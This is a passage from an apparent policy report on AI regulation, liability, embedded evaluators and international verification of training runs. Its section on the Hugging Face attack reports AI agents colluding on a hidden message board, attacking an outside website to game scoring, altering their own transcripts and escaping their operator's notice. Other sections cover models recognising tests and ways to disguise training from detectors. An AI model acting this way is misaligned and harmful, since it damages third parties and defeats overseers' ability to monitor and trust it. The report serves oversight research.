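A government could also use a blocking power for political ends. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk only months before the June order, and Just Security reports that this led some people to suspect the government was targeting the company. No public evidence settles the question, which is a reason to require published reasons and equal treatment. Even under a fair procedure, an official could do harm, because a company suspended for 45 days just before a major release might lose many of its customers, whatever the final ruling.

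Opponents also warn that American rules would help China. If American models lead Chinese ones by four to seven months, as they did in the British hacking tests, a 45-day suspension would use up between a fifth and two-fifths of that lead, assuming the developer made no progress in the meantime. Its researchers could usually keep working on other models, so the loss would be smaller. Stopping training across the industry for several months would threaten the lead much more, and the argument for such a halt depends on whether China would also slow down.

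### Would these laws protect the biggest companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging startups. The investor Marc Andreessen had written in 2023 that some chief executives wanted regulation to shield them from competitors.

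One way to test the charge is to compare what each law would require of companies of different sizes. In the table, the startup and Larkfield are assumed to sell their models in Europe, and Larkfield is assumed to earn $4 billion a year.

| Company | SB 53 | EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve people who modify an open model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations | None | None | None | None |
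| Startup that trained a 2 × 10²⁶ model, earns $40 million a year and spends $200 million | Model and incident reports | All | Model and incident reports | None |
| Laboratory that trained a 2 × 10²⁶ model, spends $7 billion a year and sells nothing | Incident reports | Probably none | Incident reports | All |
| Larkfield | All | All | All | All |

Sacks's complaint doesn't apply to most startups, which build products on other companies' models and would have no obligations. It is stronger in Europe, where the heaviest duties depend on computing power rather than revenue. The FRONTIER Act also has an unclear definition that could cover small firms. The definition counts the original training as well as later modifications, so a firm that slightly adapted a very large open model might qualify as a frontier developer. Such a firm would only have to submit reports, but the sponsors should clarify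 the definition.

The costs would be hardest on fast-growing companies. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, Larkfield would pay 0.1% of its AI spending. A company that had just entered the large tier, spending about $333 million a year on AI, would pay 1.5%. This gives Larkfield an advantage, though probably one too small to keep out a rival that can afford to train frontier models.

The third row shows the opposite fault. The FRONTIER Act requires an audit only if a company has both high revenue and high spending, so a laboratory could spend billions on superintelligence without an audit as long as it sold nothing. Ilya Sutskever founded a company with roughly that plan in 2024. Anthropic's framework would cover such a company because either high revenue or high spending is enough.

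The developers mainly reply that they have asked for rules that exempt small companies. In a 2025 response to Sacks, Amodei noted that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He said Anthropic had no reason to hurt startups because many are its customers. In September 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had pressed for regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office also defends the FRONTIER Act by saying its spending thresholds let smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape".

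The proposals also differ in what each company would give up. Anthropic's framework would keep developers open to lawsuits and let an agency restrict their models, and both could cost Anthropic a great deal. OpenAI's June plan suited OpenAI better, because it would have overridden state laws and left the decision to release a model with the developer. The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing against some of the measures that accompany these proposals. Limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation would directly weaken Anthropic's competitors, whatever their effect on safety.

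### Suing for damages

Governments and victims can also take a developer to court after an incident. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The case is a useful test because the agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking part in its own evaluation. In many possible AI disasters, a criminal would use the model to cause the harm, and the developer could blame the criminal. Here the dispute is more likely to be about what OpenAI should have expected and which precautions were reasonable. If the court ruled against OpenAI, other developers would learn that they can be held responsible for a model they never released.

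Liability is well suited to a technology that keeps producing new dangers, because courts don't need a list of them in advance. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal messages that an auditor might never have requested. But a case can take years, and the company may have replaced the model several times by then.

Liability also deters less when the harm would exceed what a company could pay. American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so an attack that killed 100,000 people would do over $1 trillion in harm. A developer with $100 billion in assets would lose everything, but it would lose no more if the attack killed ten times as many. It therefore has too little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes, which are the ones that tests and blocking powers are meant to address.

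Liability and regulation can work together if complying with regulation doesn't shield a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's framework states that compliance with a federal law should not protect a developer from state lawsuits. Toner wants audits combined with legal liability. The FRONTIER Act would leave general state laws in place, so injured people could still sue developers, but it would protect licensed verifiers from almost all claims. To win against a verifier, victims would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. That protection might persuade more firms to become verifiers, since one disaster could otherwise bankrupt them. But a verifier that carelessly approved a dangerous model would then risk little beyond losing its licence.

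## What inspectors inside a company need to see

An auditor may wrongly approve a dangerous model through carelessness or because they never saw the evidence. For example, the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A tester with access only to OpenAI's products would not have known that the prototype existed.

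### Five levels of access

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, says that its newest model has never tried to break out of a test and that its monitors would detect any attempt. How much of this an inspector can check depends on what Larkfield gives them access to.

**The finished product.** The inspector can give the model difficult tasks and watch what it does. One escape attempt would disprove the first half of the claim, but a month without one would be only weak evidence for it. The result also depends on the tools and other software around the model, as OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* explains, so an inspector with poor tools will underestimate what the model can do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Apollo Research helped to write, concludes that a rigorous audit requires more than giving a model inputs and observing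 its outputs.

Inspectors need to see **the model without its safeguards**. Larkfield switches off the filters, removes the refusal training and shows the raw chain of thought. If this version completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks and the public product completes two, the inspector learns how much the product's safety depends on the safeguards, and what a thief would get by stealing the weights. The chain of thought can also help show whether the model failed a task deliberately, but developers don't always provide it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), of Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5.

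**The weights and the activity inside the model.** An inspector with this access can train the model further, to see what other people could make it do, and can study the patterns inside the network while it runs. Those patterns may reveal that the model has recognised a test even if it writes nothing about it. Researchers are still learning to read them, so a worrying pattern is a reason to investigate rather than proof. Access to the weights also lets the inspector check that the tested copy matches the one on Larkfield's servers. Software can calculate a short fingerprint from each file, and if the fingerprints are the same, the two copies are almost certainly identical.

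**Training data, logs and pipelines.** Larkfield's claim is partly about the past, which an inspector can check only through records. The inspector can search transcripts from training and internal use for escape attempts, and can check whether training rewarded those attempts. But Larkfield decides which records to hand over, and they will not include incidents that nobody logged.

Inspectors need to talk to staff and see internal messages and records of decisions. An engineer might mention that a monitor was off for a week, or that a manager read an alert and ignored it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". People also forget things, or keep quiet to protect their jobs, so inspectors should compare what they say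 with the records.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove each one. This approach is practical for legislators too, because the claim determines which access inspectors need. Testing a claim about a public filter may require only the first two levels of access. Testing Larkfield's claim about its model's past conduct requires the last two, which companies are usually most reluctant to grant.

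### What happened in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to break into software through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main goal seems to have been to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could pass tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined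 anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour.

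### What METR could and could not check

Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood worked in OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. This gave them good access to records and some access to staff, but none to the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the model with different instructions to see whether it would do the same thing.

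The repeat visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, the company ran a broader search and supplied 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set. To test whether these were complete, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts were missing small pieces, it estimated that they captured a little over 90% of that activity.

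This comparison resembles a nuclear inspector's check of a plant's books against its stock, since two separate records should agree. It was possible only because the agents had left a second record. The agents had also altered parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The alterations METR found were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, covering matters such as which models took part, what they did and why. They left out several things that a regulator would want to know:

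- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate

METR could therefore give a detailed account of one week but could not say whether the same thing was likely to happen again.

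Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5% of the agents. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. METR reported that its AI assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR did not catch them lying but was not confident that it would have. A model from another company might have been safer, but OpenAI would have had to show its confidential records to a competitor's model.

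OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed METR to quote 30 passages of raw reasoning, and METR paraphrased others. METR stated that it had marked every other redaction important to its conclusions. One marked redaction concerned how the main model had been trained and used.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that the team was far too small and its scope too narrow. Another wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted investigators with the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes and can compel companies to produce evidence. A third replied that OpenAI had at least invited the team back twice. The criticism of the scope is fair, but the public would know much less about the attack if it had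 only OpenAI's account.

Weeks before its report came out, METR had urged companies to log incidents like this routinely and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Embedded evaluators

An investigation like METR's starts after the damage is done. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack either, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An evaluator working inside the company might have heard about this before July, if staff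 had noticed it by then.

Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the evaluators Amodei invited into Anthropic on 12 September would get desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish their key findings without editorial control by Anthropic, and describe any access it had refused them. Altman and Musk expressed support within hours. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). In October Anthropic gave METR employee-like access, and it has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture.

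Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at the largest national banks. They work for the government, they have a legal right to see the bank's records, and the bank can't send them away. Their findings are usually confidential. Embedded AI evaluators, by contrast, have some freedom to publish but no right to be at the company.

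Inspectors can also grow too close to the companies they inspect. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Two of the experts Krywko interviewed expect the same at AI companies. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, described auditors who go to Friday drinks with the staff and become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at American power plants, limits how long each may stay at one site. AI evaluators could rotate too, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

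*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would start with how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models behave as intended.

### OpenAI's first pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different job:

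- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. It also intends to test those monitors.
- **Apollo Research** will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
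- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire** will study the activity inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. The pilots provide less, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for more access. Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantial conversation with others.

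Apollo is also restricted in publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can use such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had failed for a week, but the logs didn't show the failure, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish the refusal but not what the engineer said.

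Even more importantly, Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but its agreement forbids it to publish the results. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, it could not say so in its public report. The full findings would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but neither the public nor other developers would get a warning.

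OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz is pleased that the company voluntarily invited good evaluators, but thinks it has fallen well short of Altman's pledge. Both points seem right. Another weakness is that the pilots last only six weeks, about a third of the time a developer takes to produce a model if it finishes one every 120 days.

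### The September letter

Two months before these pilots, AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, had published evaluators' own terms in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

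The letter rules out evaluators whose pay depends on their findings, who are owned or controlled by a frontier developer, or who have other significant business with one, though it does not forbid companies to pay their evaluators. It would let a company temporarily redact some information to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and security. It would also give evaluators direct contact with the company's board.

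The table compares the five conditions with what OpenAI and Anthropic have done so far. A dash marks a point that the accounts above do not settle.

| Condition | OpenAI's pilots | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Partly met: Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI approves its staff | Partly met: METR is independent, but Accenture has other business with Anthropic |
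| Several evaluators with different expertise | Met: four organisations | Met in part: METR and Accenture |
| Openness about methods, access and findings | Partly met: evaluators can describe their limits, but Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models | Partly met: METR published its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |
| Protection from retaliation | — | — |
| Access like that of senior staff | Not met | Promised; METR has had high access |

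Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to large companies. The firm has plenty of auditing experience, but publishing a damaging report would put a valuable relationship at risk. The letter's first condition is meant to prevent this conflict of interest.

Protection from retaliation may be the hardest condition to meet by contract. The letter calls for safeguards against lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unwelcome report. METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for their assessments, so the company can't cut their fees. It can still decline to invite them back, a threat that only a legal right of access would fully remove.

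### How independent are the evaluators?

METR's own report shows that the threat of losing access can influence an evaluator even when no one makes it. In a footnote, METR wrote that it depends on good relationships with companies and was conscious that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It said these considerations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Few auditors are so candid, and readers can make some allowance for a bias they know about. But evaluators shouldn't have to consider whether the wording of a finding will affect their chances of being invited back.

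Money and careers create other ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund much of the field. It gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and now heads Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

The forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, covers conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, that it has large gaps. He writes that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under review and offers him a job during the assessment at four times his salary.

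These are real weaknesses, but excluding everyone who has worked in the industry would also exclude most of the people who know where to look. A rule about future jobs would exclude fewer of them. Evaluators could promise not to work for a company, or hold shares in it, for a year or two after assessing it. OpenAI's protocols include a section on conflicts and cooling-off periods. Such rules would help in Goodfire's case. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's pilot looks a lot like contract work.

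OpenAI's power to approve individual evaluators needs a limit as well. A company has good reason to reject a security risk, but it could use the same power to reject a difficult inspector. Governments can do this to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. A neutral body could hear appeals when a company rejects an evaluator.

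### What can go wrong even with full access

Models may behave well because they recognise a test. Before Google released Gemini 4 Argon, Apollo Research found that the model misbehaved much less than earlier ones. But Argon also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and at one point greeted the evaluators who would read its reasoning, which made Apollo less confident in the good result. Argon wrote its suspicion down, but other models may not. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that some older models revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised who was talking to them, and that newer models no longer do.

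Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect to be observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't help evaluators anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, and an evaluator inside the company can address both points by running tests and reading records of ordinary work.

Those records are less useful if the evaluator sees only what the developer's monitors have flagged. OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack while it was under way, although many of the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. An evaluator's own automated searches can also miss things. METR used one to look for altered transcripts and later came across several cases that the search had missed.

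An inspector should therefore also read transcripts that nobody flagged. If 1% of transcripts contain a hidden problem, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample that size would cost about $90,000 at the rate METR spent OpenAI's credits. The inspector would still have to recognise the problem, which is difficult when a model makes a deliberate failure look like an honest mistake.

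### Secrets, security and staff

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A rival could copy a training method from a detailed report, or train its own model on published reasoning. Evaluators that work for several companies, as METR does, also bring knowledge of one company to another. Anthropic says it may redact proprietary, legally privileged and security-sensitive information, but not merely unfavourable findings. Chiodo thinks a company that starts by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be commercial and political. A better compromise would let companies shorten the public version while giving a regulator the whole report, so that someone outside the company could judge whether the cuts were justified.

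*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it would be harder to defend if the company released the affected model during the delay. The proposal still improves on the terms OpenAI described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), under which people who tested a model before release needed OpenAI's approval to publish their results.

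*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators also have secrets to protect. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model to answer them. Working inside the company makes this harder to prevent, because Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices and infrastructure.

Everyone with access to the weights is someone a spy could bribe or hack. Embedding evaluators inside the company can reduce this risk compared with sending a model elsewhere, because they can run it on the company's machines without taking a copy. GovAI lists stronger security controls among the advantages of embedding. OpenAI has disclosed a case in which outside testing went wrong. During a contractor's hacking tests, a setup error gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet, and one broke into a real website that it treated as part of the exercise.

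The shortage of qualified evaluators may limit access more than any contract. Chiodo says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role without one goes unexamined. If five developers each hosted four teams the size of Apollo's all year, they would need 120 evaluators, about as many as the whole technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025. Until there are that many, evaluators will have to choose which claims to check, and they should begin with those about internal models, which outsiders have no other way to test.

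## How one country could check another's compliance

If the United States and China agreed to limit training, each would want its own evidence that the other was complying. An evaluator working inside Anthropic might satisfy an American legislator, but a Chinese official has little reason to trust someone whom an American company invited in. American officials would have the same doubt about an evaluator at DeepSeek. Each country would also have to get its evidence without learning the other's model weights, training methods or military work, because neither government would sign a treaty that revealed those to its main rival.

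Baker and colleagues break the problem into four checks. Suppose a country declares that one of its data centres spent the spring training a particular model. Inspectors would need to answer these questions:

1. Did the declared computation really produce that model?
2. Does the model meet the rule, for example by passing an agreed safety test?
3. Did the data centre do any other large job and leave it out of the declaration?
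4. Does the country have other data centres that it never declared?

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of exposing a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the government would build one.

### Counting and locating chips

Inspection would start with a register in which each country lists its AI chips by serial number, owner and building. Inspectors would compare the register with what they find, without having to look at every chip. If 2% of the chips listed for a large site are missing, a random check of 150 listed chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, using cameras and identification marks that are hard to fake.

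New chips are fairly easy to register because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could work at a handful of factories. Chips sold before the treaty are harder to register because owners may have moved or resold them.

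Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. Location checks could keep such a register up to date between visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the reply came from less than 1,000 km away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The check would detect a move from Texas to Shanghai, but not one across town. It also fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to reply from another machine.

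Even a perfect register shows only how much computing a country could do at its declared sites. Inspectors need other methods to learn what the chips are doing.

### Records kept by the chip

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Some AI chips already have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. That software could log each job and sign a certificate that certain code, run on certain data, produced certain weights. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties submit encrypted material to a program that both have read and that outputs only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, has tried using this to run confidential safety tests.

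Chips are difficult to use for verification because the country under inspection owns them and can take them apart. Baker and colleagues cite 55 weaknesses that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's security features in 2024, and a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module using a laptop. A government would also distrust chips designed by its rival's companies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

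Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers commonly use for comparison, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. A new security feature would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

Some proposals would go further and make chips stop working unless they regularly received a new licence. This would help with hidden data centres, because the chips there would eventually shut down. But it would also let a rival switch off part of a country's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the owner issue the licences while the other country only watches.

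### Monitoring the network

Inspectors who don't trust the chips can attach their own devices outside the chips. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a device on the cables could record a random sample of the traffic. Inspectors would later compare the sample with the traffic the declared job should have produced.

The device can output a fingerprint of the traffic instead of the data itself, and inspectors could later compare that fingerprint with the original data in a secure place.

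A device close to the chips could record nearly everything, but Baker and colleagues say manufacturers would have to redesign some networking hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the simpler approach of recording what enters and leaves the data centre over its link to the outside world. Inspectors would have no record of the traffic between the chips inside, so they would still have to work out whether the declared jobs explain the recorded data.

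Both governments would worry that the devices were built for spying or sabotage. To guard against this, they could agree on one simple, public design, take random units apart, and limit how much information each device may send. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and list analyzing the traffic as an unsolved problem. Assuming the work will take longer seems safer for a treaty between rivals, since each government would want its own hackers to attack the devices before it relied on them.

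### Telling training from ordinary use

A power meter reveals much less about a company's secrets. In large-scale training, the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Answering customers' questions produces a less regular pattern. Inspectors could therefore use power readings to check whether a site is following a rule that lets it serve customers but not train models.

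Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including idling. Their software distinguished AI training, AI use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from only five seconds of data, even for models that were new to it.

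They also tried to disguise training in four ways. They tested the detection software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught training at least 99% of the time for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% of the time for the remaining one. Adding a rule aimed at that disguise raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

A treaty might allow only one power meter for a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this case with simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). When the operator did not try to hide training, their method detected it in at least 96% of the five-minute samples that contained it, and raised a false alarm in 1% of the samples that did not. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of samples, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of disguised runs.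 In small experiments, disguised training took 93% to 267% more computation to get the same result, so a cheating operator would need roughly two to four times as many chips.

These results are encouraging, though nobody has repeated the second study with measurements from a real data centre. At the study's daily false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meters at 500 sites would also produce about 180 false alarms a year, and inspectors would have to investigate each one.

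Reinforcement learning may cause the opposite mistake, because a model spends much of that stage writing answers, which could look like serving customers. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did not include this stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that detection becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training across several cloud providers.

### Re-running part of the computation

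In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a training run after it has finished. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, loads the weights saved at the start of each one, repeats the training and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. The match will only be approximate, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time.

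If a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 100 of them, an inspector who repeats 30 random intervals has a 96% chance of including at least one of the false ones. If the whole run took 10²⁶ operations, the check would take 3 × 10²⁴. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need 87 days. The inspecting country would therefore need a substantial data centre of its own or have to accept smaller samples.

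A successful check shows that the declared computation produces the declared model. The chips may also have done other work, so inspectors would add up all the declared jobs and compare the total with the power readings. If a site with 32,000 H100s ran at full power for 90 days but its declared jobs account for only 80 of them, the chips could have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations in the other ten, which is more than the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. The developer might reply that its software was inefficient, so inspectors would need a good estimate of how fast the jobs should have run.

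A determined cheat could also construct data or code that makes a false history pass. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgery among the unsolved research problems.

### Protecting the secrets

To re-run any of the training, inspectors need the weights, data and code, which the other country wants to protect. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries build, inspect and guard. The developer sends its files there encrypted. Computers inside confirm that the files match the fingerprints recorded earlier, run the agreed tests, and report little more than a pass or a fail.

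Each side would control the part it worried about most. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting country would supply and secure the computers so that it could trust the answer, and the other country would monitor everything that left the building. The inspecting country could also run safety tests there without revealing its questions, and the developer would not have to reveal its model.

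A bare pass or fail is less useful when the evidence is ambiguous. Human inspectors would want to ask follow-up questions, and each answer would reveal more information. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might one day do this work, because their operators could erase what the agents had learned. Both governments would then have to trust the agents, which would bring back many of the problems of testing models. The building would also be a major target for spies, and Harack and colleagues say research is still needed to produce a realistic plan for securing one.

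### Readiness and cost

The table covers the methods for checking declared sites. Its readiness judgements assume that the two countries distrust each other, and most methods would be ready sooner between allies.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and counts | How many chips stand at declared sites | Usable now | Inspectors' time, and tracing chips sold earlier |
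| Location checks | That a chip has not moved far | Soon, for chips that can sign a reply securely | Trusted servers in many places |
| Records kept by the chip | Which code and data produced a model | Years away | Possibly replacing millions of chips |
| Network monitoring | Whether traffic fits the declared jobs | Months for simple devices; probably years for reliable analysis | New devices in every large data centre |
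| Power meters | Whether chips appear to be training | Early tests only | Small for one meter per building; larger for one per chip |
| Re-running samples | Whether a declared run produced the declared model | Possible with an honest developer; tests for forgery are unfinished | A secure data centre for inspectors |

Very little money had gone into this work when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. They counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for related hardware. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer that spends $5 billion a year on AI, would spend that much in about a day.

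### The size of a forbidden training run

How easily a country could hide a training run depends on how many chips the run needs. Suppose a treaty forbids any run above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer wants to break the limit in 90 days using H100s.

- 90 days = about 7.8 million seconds
- 10²⁶ ÷ 7.8 million = about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- 1.3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = about 32,000 chips

Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the site would draw about 45 megawatts (MW). The chips alone would cost nearly $1 billion.

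The H100 first shipped in 2022. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put the performance of Nvidia's newer B300 at about 2.5 times the H100's. At that ratio, the same run would take about 13,000 B300s, which would draw about 26 MW if each needed 2 kilowatts in all. A developer willing to spend a full year on the run would need only about 3,200 B300s, drawing about 6 MW.

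The developer could also divide the work among several sites. Thirteen sites with about 1,000 B300s each would draw only 2 MW apiece. Chips in different cities exchange data more slowly, and if this cut their output by a third, the developer would need about 19 sites. Harack and colleagues assume that future developers will lose very little efficiency this way, so that their proposals will still work if that proves true. Inspectors would then have to find small data centres as well as large ones.

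### Finding undeclared sites

The search could begin with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Public information links 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million might remain unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three days. The untraced chips probably have many owners, so a million is an upper limit on how many one cheat could have.

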